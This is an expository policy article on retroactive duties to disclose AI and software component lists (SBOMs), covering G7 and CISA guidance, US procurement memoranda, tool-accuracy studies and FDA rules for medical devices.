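# Requiring disclosure of AI components in products already sold

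## What an AI component list contains and what makes a duty retroactive

Manufacturers build AI models into machines, medical devices and household goods that stay in use for years. The seller has often made only part of the product. It may have bought the model from a supplier, and the supplier may have fine-tuned a base model (an already trained model, often published by someone else), which means training it further on additional data for a particular use. A fault in any of these parts can affect every product that contains it, and owners can act on the fault only if they know their product contains that part. Several governments have therefore adopted or proposed rules that require companies to disclose the AI models, training data or third-party parts used to make their products.

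When a disclosure rule takes effect, many products are already in factories, hospitals and homes. A retroactive duty requires disclosure for products sold or put into use before the duty began. It covers legacy products, which are products still in use that were designed before the rule and whose makers may no longer support them. The engineers who built them may have left, their suppliers may have closed, and nobody may have kept the records the rule now requires, because no rule required them at the time. Whether a retroactive duty can work depends partly on what a component list must contain and partly on how the law applies the duty to earlier products.

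### The software component list

AI component lists are all modeled on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the software parts in a product and how they depend on each other. The inventory is nested because most programs include libraries that other people wrote, and those libraries include further libraries.

The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies issued on 29 July 2026. It replaces a 2021 text from a US Commerce Department agency and creates no legal requirement. Nine of its 17 data fields describe the list itself, such as its author, its date and the tool that generated it. The other eight describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependency relationship, hash value and hash algorithm.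 A hash is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from a file. The string changes if the file does, so two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same file.

Component lists mainly help owners find affected products quickly. An owner who hears of a flaw in a library can search the lists for it instead of writing to every vendor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its partners used Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a very common logging library, to illustrate how much faster this is. The search only works if the lists are complete, so CISA and its partners want a list to cover every component, including the indirect ones. A reader who does not find the faulty library can then conclude that the product is safe from that flaw.

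### What the G7 guidance adds for AI

AI systems are software, so all of this applies to them, but a list of libraries leaves out most of what determines how a model behaves. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published guidance on the minimum elements of an "SBOM for AI", grouped into seven clusters. An AI component list in this sense is a software inventory that also covers models, datasets and the services an AI system calls.

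| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: author, version, format, signature, tool, date |
| System level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole: its components, producer, data flows and intended application area |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training, properties and limits |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The data behind each model, across its whole life cycle |
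| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list if one exists |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policy information, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security benchmarks and operating figures such as uptime |

That makes 50 elements, although *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, counts 48. The group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own, but left it out, partly because safety rules in some jurisdictions may cover this.

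Some of the model fields carry over from software. One is the hash, which the author computes from the file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. An author without access to the file should write "unknown". The producer field also carries over, but several firms may have shaped one model, so the group allows multiple entries and suggests naming the companies involved in pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning.

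Lineage, the record of which earlier model a model came from, is part of the model description, alongside capabilities and known limitations, rather than a separate field. It may be the most valuable entry on the list for anyone tracing a fault, since a weakness in a popular base model can pass to models derived from it. Friedman and Leiserson give lineage its own field, and warn that it becomes hard to document after heavy retraining or after a developer merges several models. The training properties field covers techniques such as supervised or unsupervised learning, the stages of fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A link to existing documentation is enough to fill it.

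The dataset cluster has fields for the name, description, content, identifier, hash, licence, statistical properties and sensitivity of the data (whether they include personal or copyrighted material, for instance), and for the tools and older datasets used to produce the data. Provenance is the most demanding entry. It covers where the data came from, how they were collected (by web crawling or commercial agreement, say), every cleaning and labelling step, the creator and, for synthetic data, the method of generation. Friedman and Leiserson put data origin and processing history among the fields that still need work before they can be standardised, because a firm that receives data already processed may be unable to find out what was done to them earlier.

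The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes its minimum elements as "not mandatory" and says that they create no requirements, standards or legislation. Friedman and Leiserson object that a list nobody has to follow can hardly set a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way. Voluntary guidance can still acquire force. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), points to contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules as the usual routes. A legislature could also use the list of fields in a retroactive duty, which would hold old products to a standard that experts wrote with current development practice in mind.

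Filling in an AI component list is harder than finding a file format for it. SPDX, one of the two widely used formats for software lists, gained profiles for AI models and datasets in April 2024, as *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes. But information is often missing, even for models that are public today. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an open-source generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Every resulting list had the required structure, but 73% included a licence, 39% dataset information and 17% technical limitations. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

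None of the lists included information about training, intended use or ethical considerations. Their absence across almost 98,000 models is probably partly due to the generator, which may not extract those fields at all. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The generator is a less likely explanation for the 39% figure for datasets, because it could find datasets when publishers declared them in the expected place.

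### Unknown and withheld

An empty field may mean that the author didn't know the answer, withheld it or skipped the question. The 2021 baseline had an element for "known unknowns", but organisations that used it complained that it was unclear. Under the 2026 version from CISA and its partners, an author who leaves out required information should say whether it is unknown or withheld. The author should also have a process for questions about redacted security information, and a recipient may treat the list as incomplete if essential component data are withheld.

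When a component list for a product on sale now marks an entry "withheld" or "unknown", the gap may be temporary, because the vendor can go back to its supplier and a buyer can refuse to buy until the answer arrives. Neither is possible for a product bought years ago whose supplier no longer exists, so the owner has to decide what to do about the gap. If the entry is "withheld", an answer exists, and a regulator's order, a contract claim or a confidentiality agreement might produce it. If it is "unknown", writing to the vendor again is probably a waste of time, and the owner would do better to spend money on testing, extra safeguards or a replacement. An owner who sees only a blank cannot choose between these courses and may assume there was nothing to report.

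The rule has weaknesses. "Unknown" means unknown to the author, so an author who never looked can write it truthfully. A vendor could also write it falsely to hide something, and an outsider would struggle to prove that it was false. The correct label also depends on who writes the list. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. Such a developer would mark those fields "withheld" in its own list, but a machine builder that uses the model and was refused the information would have to mark them "unknown".

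The rule on missing information from CISA and its partners covers general software fields but not AI fields. The G7 guidance tells list authors to write "unknown" for a missing version or model hash, but gives no such instruction for provenance or training. Friedman and Leiserson argue that AI lists should also record missing provenance explicitly. A retroactive duty would need at least that, and ideally a separate answer for information the list author has not yet tried to find.

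### A press camera from 2021

An invented example shows how a product's age affects the fields. In 2021 a manufacturer sold a factory camera designed to last 15 years, until 2036. The camera monitors the opening of a metal press and stops the press when it detects a hand. A subcontractor made the camera's vision model by fine-tuning a public base model. The subcontractor has since closed, but the manufacturer is still in business and has kept the firmware (the software stored in the device), the contract, a delivery note and the results of its own acceptance tests. The delivery note refers to "a public model" without naming it, and the subcontractor never handed over the training images.

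In the table, "known" means the manufacturer's files contain the answer, "recoverable" means somebody could still work it out, and "lost" means nobody who can be reached has it. The dataset rows describe the images the subcontractor used for fine-tuning.

| Field | What the manufacturer can enter | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | The subcontractor's name for it, from the delivery note | Known |
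| Model identifier | None exists, but the manufacturer can issue its own | Recoverable |
| Model version | The number in each firmware release | Known |
| Model timestamp | The delivery date | Known |
| Model producer | The subcontractor; the base model's publisher is missing | Part known, part recoverable |
| Model description | Purpose and tested limits; lineage stops at "a public model" | Part known, part recoverable |
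| Model hash value and algorithm | Computed today from the weights in the firmware | Recoverable |
| Model properties | Architecture and size, read from the same file | Recoverable |
| Model input-output properties | Video frames in, stop signal out | Known |
| Model training properties | "Fine-tuned"; the stages and settings are gone | Lost |
| Model licence | Depends on the base model's terms | Recoverable |
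| Model external references | The base model's documentation, once someone identifies the model | Recoverable |
| Dataset name | No record | Lost |
| Dataset description | Private images for fine-tuning | Known |
| Dataset content | Pictures of hands at presses; number and format are gone | Part known, part lost |
| Dataset identifier | No record | Lost |
| Dataset hash | Impossible without the files | Lost |
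| Dataset provenance | Which factories, who took the pictures, who labelled them | Lost |
| Dataset statistical properties | For example, the share of gloved hands | Lost |
| Dataset sensitivity | Pictures of people at work, so probably personal data | Part known |
| Dataset dependency relationship | Labelling tools, and any older dataset behind this one | Lost |
| Dataset licence | The contract's clause on rights in the images | Known |

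The other clusters are easier to fill in. The manufacturer knows its own system's name, version and data flows, and it creates the metadata when it writes the list. It can also identify the ordinary software libraries without the original development tools. CISA's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents* (2023) describes an "analyzed" list, which a tool produces by examining the finished software, and cites legacy firmware as a case where this helps. It also cautions that such a list can contain omissions and errors where the tool fails to recognise a component. A careful author would therefore record that the list was made after the build.

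The table's fields that describe a file can generally be filled in as long as the file exists, and every camera contains the weights. Fields that describe what people did before the camera went on sale can be filled in only if someone recorded it and kept the record. Lineage is an intermediate case, because comparing the weights with published models can sometimes identify the base model. Even then, the base model's training data may remain unknown, because few public models declare theirs.

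A safety manager at the factory would most like to know about the lost fields. If the training pictures showed only bare hands, the camera might miss a gloved one, and the manufacturer can't tell from its files whether they did. The manufacturer can test whether the camera detects gloved hands, but such tests only cover conditions that someone thinks to check.

### Four ways to treat older products

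Suppose a duty to supply an AI component list begins on 1 January 2028. The legislature has four main options for the camera, and can combine them.

A law can exempt older products completely, which lawyers call grandfathering. The duty then covers only what manufacturers sell from 2028 on, and factories get the information only as they replace their equipment. A camera with a 15-year life sold in December 2027 could run without a list until 2042.

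A disclosure law can exempt products already sold until they are changed. A clause that ends the exemption when a product is changed enough is called a modification trigger, and its effect depends on what counts as enough. A new vision model surely counts and a new mounting bracket surely does not, but a firmware update that adjusts the detection threshold could go either way. One advantage of the trigger is that manufacturers have to provide the information when their engineers are already working on the product. But it may also discourage improvement, because a manufacturer that knows it cannot document its 2021 model has a reason to leave the model alone, even if retraining would make it safer.

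A later deadline applies the full duty to older products but gives their makers longer to comply, perhaps until 2030. This suits products whose records exist but are disorganized, or whose suppliers are slow to reply. It doesn't help with the lost rows of the table, which will be no easier to fill in 2030 than in 2028. A long delay can make things worse if more suppliers close in the meantime.

The fourth treatment sets a look-back period, the number of past years the duty covers. With a five-year period, the 2028 duty covers sales since January 2023, which excludes the camera, but a ten-year period goes back to January 2018 and includes it. Because a look-back usually counts from the date of sale, it can cover products that customers have since scrapped, unless the drafters limit it to those still in use.

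Only the later deadline and the look-back period impose a retroactive duty outright. A modification trigger imposes one only if the product is modified, which the manufacturer can partly control.

### Describing an old product and penalising its sale

American courts' standard test for whether a new law is impermissibly retroactive comes from the Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf left a Texas plastic-bag factory in 1986 after a colleague had repeatedly harassed her, and she sued in 1989, when the law did not allow damages for such harassment. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, Congress passed a statute that did. She sought damages under the new statute, but the Court refused to apply it to her case.

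Under the test, a court first looks for an express statement from Congress about the statute's reach and follows it if there is one. Otherwise, the court asks whether the statute would impair rights a party had when it acted, increase its liability for past conduct, or "impose new duties with respect to transactions already completed". A statute that would do any of these things has retroactive effect and does not apply to past events unless Congress clearly intended it to. The Court added that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations, and that a new law about relief for the future can apply in a case that began earlier. Punitive damages for past conduct, however, would raise a serious constitutional question because they resemble criminal punishment.

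Fining a manufacturer for having sold a camera in 2021 without a component list would be retroactive, because the sale was lawful and is over, and the manufacturer can do nothing now to avoid the penalty. A duty to file a list by 2030 looks much more like regulation of present conduct, because the manufacturer breaks it only by failing to act after the law is in force.

This difference does not settle every case. A duty that exists only because of a sale in 2021 could still count as a new duty about a completed transaction, and manufacturers would argue that it does. Drafters can reduce this risk by stating expressly whether the duty covers products already sold, because courts will follow that statement unless a constitutional limit prevents it. They can also attach the duty to continuing conduct, such as supporting or selling the product. The *Landgraf* presumption guides courts in reading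 federal statutes, and other legal systems have their own rules.

Lost records also make it harder to tell whether a duty is retroactive. Suppose the manufacturer threw out its correspondence with the subcontractor in 2023, when no law required it to keep any. If it is fined in 2030 because it cannot fill in the provenance field, the fine is formally for an incomplete filing but in substance punishes it for discarding the records. A rule that accepts a truthful "unknown" avoids that result, and can still penalise the manufacturer for filing nothing, making a false entry, or writing "unknown" for a hash that it could compute in an afternoon.

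## Software component lists in United States government purchasing

The closest precedent for requiring AI component lists is the American government's attempt to get software bills of materials (SBOMs) from the companies that sell it software. The attempt began with an executive order in May 2021. Seven months later, a serious flaw was found in Log4j, a small logging library, and buyers without such lists had trouble telling which of their products contained it.

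### The search for Log4j

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events, such as a failed login. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a feature that allowed a logged message to make the program request data from another server. An attacker who could get text of their choice into the log could use the feature to make the program fetch and run hostile code. The flaw, called Log4Shell, became public on 9 December 2021, and the developers released a fix the next day. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second to exploit the flaw.

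The Log4j fix was free and quick to download, but organisations first had to find out where they were running the software. The fullest account of that search is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), for which a panel of federal officials and private experts consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals. Java developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, so many organisations ran it without having chosen it. Log4j's developers did not know who used their code. An organisation could search the software its own programmers had written, but for software it had bought, it depended on the vendor to check and reply. Common scanning methods did not reliably find copies buried inside other components.

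CISA responded with a public catalogue of vulnerable products, which it compiled with researchers and vendors. The catalogue was a component list in reverse, naming the products that contained one library, and CISA had to build it while attacks were under way.

One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. That total includes upgrades and temporary defences, so finding where the department used Log4j took only part of the time. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that coped best already knew where they used Log4j and had well-run inventories of their systems, but that few organisations were in that position.

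None of this proves that SBOMs would have helped. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used them, and none reported finding a vulnerable copy of Log4j that way. It blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation for recipients. The first federal baseline for the lists' contents was also only five months old when the flaw became public. The finding is therefore weak evidence about what mature lists could do, but it is a reason for caution about guidance that presents Log4Shell as the standard argument for SBOMs.

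The Board also warned that its 90-day review had not reached every sector, and that makers and users of medical devices, internet-connected devices and home networking equipment might have had different experiences. These products are the most likely to stay in use for years without updates. The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in systems for a decade or longer.

### What agencies could demand, and what they still can

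Executive Order 14028 of 12 May 2021 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on secure software development, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, to make agencies follow it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as requiring every company that sells software to the government to supply a complete software bill of materials (SBOM), but OMB applied the order more loosely.

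OMB's memorandum M-22-18 of 14 September 2022, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), required agencies to obtain a self-attestation, a signed statement in which the producer says it follows secure development practices. Agencies "may" also require an SBOM in a solicitation, depending on how critical the software was. Announcing the memorandum, the White House (2022), in *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain to Deliver a Secure Government Experience*, promised that it would let the government quickly identify security gaps when new vulnerabilities appeared. The required attestations could not do this, because they describe how a company works and name no components. They would not have shown an agency which of its software contained Log4j, for example. An official at the meeting that Hamer and colleagues report compared attestation to a clean kitchen,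 which can still produce dangerous food.

The memorandum covered software developed after it took effect, and existing software only once it had been modified by a major version change. OMB's example was a move from version 2.5 to 3.0. The definition of software included firmware and products containing software, so a device such as the press camera could fall within it. The section on attestations also mentioned "software renewals", but it is unclear whether the memorandum covered an unchanged older product when its licence was renewed.

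A trigger based on version numbers is easy to apply and does not discourage small security patches. But the producer chooses the numbers, so a company that wants to stay exempt can label a large revision 2.6 instead of 3.0. Important changes can also be exempt when the producer is not trying to avoid the rule. The Log4j developers released their December 2021 fixes as versions 2.15.0, 2.16.0, 2.17.0 and 2.17.1, none of which counts as a major change under OMB's scheme.

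If a producer could not attest to a practice, OMB required it to identify the practice, document what it did instead and draw up a plan to fix the gap. The agency could keep using the software if it found this satisfactory. Agencies had 270 days to collect attestations for critical software and 365 days for other software, and could ask for extensions or, in exceptional circumstances, temporary waivers.

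At the July 2025 meeting, 12 people from six federal agencies, promised anonymity, told three researchers how the optional rule on SBOMs worked in practice. Some vendors said they could not produce a list. Others sent partial lists, or said they used open-source software but did not name the packages. When agencies pressed them, vendors replied that nobody could force them to supply a full SBOM without a direct government requirement. Participants were dismayed but agreed that the SBOM language was voluntary. A sample of 12 people is too small to show how common such refusals are, but the vendors' argument was correct on the text of M-22-18.

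The officials described several ways to respond when a vendor refused to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM). Large agencies could use their buying power, but smaller ones could not, and some software had no alternative. Agencies could also take legal action under a contract, but participants thought this a waste of public money. One participant suggested observing how the software behaved, then asking the vendor either to confirm the findings with an SBOM or to allow a simulation. Another had obtained the source code, built the software from it and generated a component list during the build. This works only if the vendor still has the source code and will share it.

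On 23 January 2026 OMB rescinded M-22-18 and its companion, M-23-16. In its new memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), OMB called the earlier rules "unproven and burdensome" and said they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), a post on the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, describes this as a move from a uniform approach to requirements that each agency tailors.

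The change ended the general duty to collect attestations, but SBOMs remained an option for each agency, as they had been since 2022. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may still use the attestation form, and they may write contracts that require a producer to provide a current SBOM on request. For cloud services, OMB says that such a term should cover the software running in production. The memorandum neither mentions nor withdraws Executive Order 14028.

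For products already in use, an agency can add a disclosure term to the contract when it buys, renews or extends support, and a vendor that wants the business has a reason to agree. An agency that bought a device outright in 2019 and pays for no support has no such bargaining power. The government-wide attestation rule lasted three years and four months, much less than the working life of most industrial equipment.

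### How complete the lists are and who reads them

A vendor that agrees to supply an SBOM will usually generate it with a tool, and recent studies have tested the common tools on thousands of software projects. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined the lists that GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, generates automatically. It checked the lists for 10,000 projects, 1,000 in each of ten programming languages, and found that none met the 2021 federal baseline.

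That result is less serious than it sounds, because the lists failed for not naming each component's supplier, a field that CISA and its partners have since replaced because it had proved ambiguous. Missing version numbers matter more to an owner searching for a flaw. GitHub's lists generally gave versions for the components a project calls directly, but they included the components underneath only where the parent's version was available. Such lists are weakest several layers down, where Log4j often sat.

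Bhuiyan and colleagues also compared GitHub's lists with those of three other generators. GitHub's lists could be matched to more known vulnerabilities in nearly every language, partly because they more often included a standard identifier for each package, but accurate matching still depended on having the exact version. The sample favoured the tools because the researchers picked the most popular projects with at least five contributors and a change within the past two years. The tools are likely to do worse on abandoned software.

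Tools also differ in which components they list for the same product. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) covers 55,444 lists that six tools made from 3,287 real projects. Consistency between tools in detecting packages was as low as 7.84% to 12.77% across languages, and accuracy on package licences was below 20%. When the researchers repeated the test a year later, the tools' results were often inconsistent with those of their earlier versions. An owner who compares two lists for an unchanged machine could therefore find differences caused entirely by the tools.

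Such disagreement can mean that a tool misses components or lists ones that are not there. *Challenges of Producing Software Bill Of Materials for Java* (2023) compared the tools' output with the true dependencies of several Java projects. For a project with 54 dependencies, one tool listed 125, of which 29 were correct, so staff using its list would look for components the project does not contain. Another listed 24, of which 23 were correct, and so missed more than half of the real dependencies. Officials at the July 2025 meeting said that there had been no SBOM tools in 2021, and that by 2025 tools were close to producing good lists but that getting one still took work.

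There is less evidence on what recipients do with the lists, and most of it is discouraging. The 2025 study *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* ranks producing SBOMs among the 11 least adopted security tasks at software organisations, and reports that using the SBOMs they receive is "not yet happening". Some interviewees may still have seen the lists as a box-ticking exercise. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, found that most of the studies it covered reported a lack of widespread use, and that managing vulnerabilities was the use they discussed most. Plans to adopt SBOMs have been more common than actual use for some time. In a 2022 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, cited in *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025), 76% were working on adopting SBOMs, though respondents were unsure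 what value the lists would have for customers.

Some recipients have found SBOMs useful. One official at the 2025 meeting said that an SBOM removed the need for a full source code analysis of each new version, because staff could look only at the components that had changed. This benefit applies only to products that still get new versions. For a machine whose maker has stopped updating it, the list is useful mainly when someone discovers a flaw in an old component.

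### Lists made from finished software

Most of these measurements come from projects whose source files are available, which gives generators the best information. When developers build a program, the build system reads a file that names each library it needs, downloads a specific version of each and often records those versions in a second file. A tool that runs during the build can copy the exact names and versions. CISA and its partners now want every SBOM to state its "generation context", meaning whether it was made before, during or after the build, to help readers judge how far to trust the rest of it.

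For many legacy products, only the last option remains. The manufacturer has the finished program, known as the binary, but may have lost the source code or the old computers and compilers that could rebuild it. A binary contains instructions for a processor, which doesn't need library names to run them. The build may also have merged a dozen libraries into one file, removed their function names and dropped code the program never calls.

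An analysis tool therefore has to work out the contents by looking for leftover text, such as a copyright notice with a version number, and by comparing pieces of the code with a database of known libraries. It can miss a library that the manufacturer altered or compiled with unusual settings, and it cannot recognise one that is missing from its database. It may also identify a library correctly but get the version wrong, which is a serious mistake if the flaw affects only some versions.

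Repairs can also make an accurate component list misleading. During the Log4j emergency, some engineers who could not upgrade deleted the file in the library that contained the vulnerable code. A copy repaired this way is safe from the original flaw but keeps its old version number. An owner who checked a list that correctly recorded that number would think the product was vulnerable unless they also had the repair history.

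Binaries show what the manufacturer shipped, while a list made from source files may include testing tools that never reached the customer. Binary analysis can also check an existing list. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a tool called JBomAudit, which compares a Java program's software bill of materials (SBOM) with its binary to check whether the listed dependencies are accurate. A regulator could use the same approach to catch obvious omissions in a manufacturer's filing, even if nobody could produce a complete list from the binary alone.

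### Creating supply and demand for AI lists

In the June 2026 Institute for Security and Technology memo, Leiserson and Allan Friedman, who led much of the federal work on SBOMs, try to apply this experience to AI. They argue that AI component lists will spread only if policy works on supply and demand together. Supply means agreed fields and the tools to complete them, while demand means contracts or regulations that give vendors a reason to fill them in.

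They see a danger in pursuing either standard fields or government demand alone. If no customer is waiting for the lists, an effort to agree on fields could become an "academic exercise" and drag on without a deadline. If governments demand lists before anyone has agreed on the contents, each buyer will ask for something different, and vendors will have to provide the same information in several forms and may fight the requirement. A softer demand, that vendors keep component records internally and answer questions about them, could start today. But customers would have to take vendors' word that the records exist, and they would still have to write to each vendor in an emergency, as they did in December 2021.

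Under the proposal, a working group from industry, government, academia and civil society would define the minimum contents of a component list, while policymakers would commit to a timetable that ends in a requirement. Its model legislation gives an official 540 days to finalise the contents and another 180 days to write them into procurement rules, about two years in all. In the meantime, contractors would keep an inventory good enough to assess any newly discovered risk promptly.

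The federal record supports the argument that demand has to be firm. The fields for SBOMs were agreed in July 2021, and tools for them came on the market soon afterwards. More than 24 commercial and open-source products were entered in a CISA showcase in 2024. Vendors could still refuse to provide a list because no rule required one, and the officials who met in 2025 had no directive to cite. Supply had moved ahead of demand, much as Friedman and Leiserson fear will happen with AI.

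The evidence is weaker for their claim that compliance is easy to check. They note that a buyer can readily tell whether a list exists and is properly formed, which keeps enforcement cheap, and that a component found in the product but missing from the list could be a breach of contract on its face. But the studies show that a properly formed list can still omit most of the components, and the buyer would first have to find the omission. That is even harder for an AI model, because training data leave no file in the product to compare with the list.

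Their plan also gives recipients less attention than the evidence warrants. It would assign one working group to develop uses for the lists, and they accept that the data alone do not significantly improve a customer's security. Federal buyers also intended to develop uses for SBOMs, but researchers found almost nobody reading them. Requiring lists creates work for vendors immediately, but buyers gain only if they have the software and staff to search them. If an agency had to show that it could run such a search within a few days, it would soon notice which lists were unusable and could send them back.

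Owners of older products would benefit only indirectly. The model clause applies to AI systems that a contractor provides under a given contract, so it does not cover a system bought earlier unless a new support contract includes it. However, a vendor still selling a product it designed in 2021 would have to document the old design under the new rules, and that list could help owners of identical units sold earlier. Procurement rules could extend that benefit cheaply by requiring the vendor to share the list with existing customers.

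### When a list pays for itself

Whether preparing SBOMs is worth the effort depends on how often somebody needs to search for a flawed component. Suppose a manufacturer sells 200 products, supports five versions of each, and needs 20 hours to prepare and check one SBOM. Covering all 1,000 versions takes 20,000 hours. Without SBOMs, a major search for a flawed library takes 8,000 hours, or eight hours per version. With complete SBOMs, it takes 1,000 hours. Each search is then 7,000 hours shorter, and the total time saved exceeds the preparation time during the third search.

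These figures are invented. The most doubtful is the 20 hours, followed by the assumption that the lists are complete. If only some lists are complete and the others are clearly marked as incomplete, staff can rely on the complete ones but must examine the remaining versions by hand, which takes as long per version as before. Each search then saves 8,000*c* − 1,000 hours, where *c* is the share of versions with a complete list.

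| Versions with a complete list | Hours per search | Hours saved per search | Searches needed to recover 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 7,000 | 3 |
| 80% | 2,600 | 5,400 | 4 |
| 60% | 4,200 | 3,800 | 6 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 7 |
| 25% | 7,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 12.5% | 8,000 | 0 | Never |

As the share of product versions with component lists falls, the number of emergencies a manufacturer needs to recover the cost of the lists rises slowly at first and then very quickly. A manufacturer with lists for four-fifths of its versions is nearly as well off as one with lists for all of them, but one with lists for a quarter would need 20 emergencies.

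Unmarked gaps are worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 versions contain the flawed library, but the lists reveal only 70 of them. Nobody knows which of the other 930 lists are wrong, so a careful manufacturer has to examine all 930 versions by hand. That takes 7,440 hours on top of the 1,000 spent on the lists. The total of 8,440 hours is longer than the search would have taken without any lists, although staff find the first 70 versions much sooner. A less careful manufacturer stops after 1,000 hours and leaves 30 vulnerable versions with its customers. Marking a list as incomplete takes a few minutes and prevents both outcomes.

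A retroactive duty would also cover retired versions that customers still use. Suppose the manufacturer has five of these for each product and can document them only from binaries, with each list taking 30 hours and half turning out complete. The extra 1,000 lists would take 30,000 hours to write and reduce the work of each search by 3,000 hours, so recovering the time would take ten searches. A retired version no longer changes, so its list needs writing only once, whereas CISA and its partners expect a new list with every release of a current product.

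The calculation also leaves out the time customers spend on their own searches. If 100 customers each spend 40 hours per emergency tracking down retired versions, and the lists halve that time, the customers together save 2,000 hours per emergency. With those savings included, it takes six searches instead of ten to recover the time spent on the lists for retired versions. But the manufacturer spends all 30,000 hours and still needs ten searches to recover them, so it has little reason to document retired products unless customers pay for the lists or a law requires them.

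## Medical devices approved before the component rules

In December 2022 the US Congress made software component lists compulsory for medical devices. It did this by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices before they go on sale. Hospitals already owned a very large number of older devices, and the requirement applies to these only if a manufacturer changes a device so much that FDA has to review it again. FDA's ordinary review rules determine how much change is enough.

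### Which devices need a list

The section applies to "cyber devices". According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a cyber device contains software that its manufacturer validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has technical features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA counts connectors such as USB and serial ports as meeting the internet condition, so a bedside monitor can qualify even if no hospital has ever put it online.

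The manufacturer has to submit an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components. It must also have a plan for handling vulnerabilities found after sale and make updates and patches available. These duties apply to applications submitted since 29 March 2023 through any of the main routes to market. FDA gave applicants until 1 October 2023 to adjust. Since then, it has put applications made on the electronic form for the most common route on hold if the cybersecurity answers are inaccurate or the attachments are missing.

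Enforcement is easy before clearance because the manufacturer can't sell the device until it files the list. FDA can't withhold clearance from a device it already cleared in 2015. To get a list for that device, the law would have to require one, and FDA would then have to find the manufacturer and pursue it.

Section 524B requires the manufacturer to give its component list to FDA but gives hospitals no right to it. FDA recommends that manufacturers also make component information available to users. In its guidance, FDA also asks for each component's level of support and the date support ends. The general federal baseline doesn't include these details, which matter for long-lived equipment. A manufacturer that can't supply some of the information should explain why to FDA.

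FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) is the current version of the guidance and replaced one from June 2025. The certification body NSF found no new technical requirements in it (*FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance*, 2026). The revision mostly aligns the text with FDA's new rules on manufacturers' quality systems. FDA's recommendations also cover devices that need no application (see the copy of the text in Innolitics' *2026 Cybersecurity Guidance*, 2026), but for those devices they remain recommendations.

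### How an older device comes under the rule

If a manufacturer changes a device that FDA authorised earlier, and the change needs FDA's review, section 524B applies to the new application. For most devices, that application is a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) when a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

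Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity generally needs no new 510(k). This avoids discouraging patches, but it also lets a manufacturer patch an infusion pump cleared in 2016 for a decade without filing an SBOM. Adding a wireless connection to the pump would probably require a new application, which would include an SBOM.

Even then, the list describes only the new version. Hospitals that bought the pump in 2016 may still run the old version, and section 524B doesn't require the manufacturer to document it. The list may help these hospitals if most of the software is the same, but they would have to find out which components changed.

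AI devices have another way to change without triggering the rule. FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes modifications in advance and then makes them without another application. FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A manufacturer with a plan from 2021 could retrain its model several times within the plan's limits without ever submitting an SBOM.

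How much a manufacturer must file after a change also depends on whether the change affects cybersecurity. FDA's examples of changes unlikely to affect it include a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. Retraining a diagnostic model on data from new patients often fits that description. Retraining may alter the model's medical behaviour more than any other change to the device, but this part of FDA's guidance is about cybersecurity.

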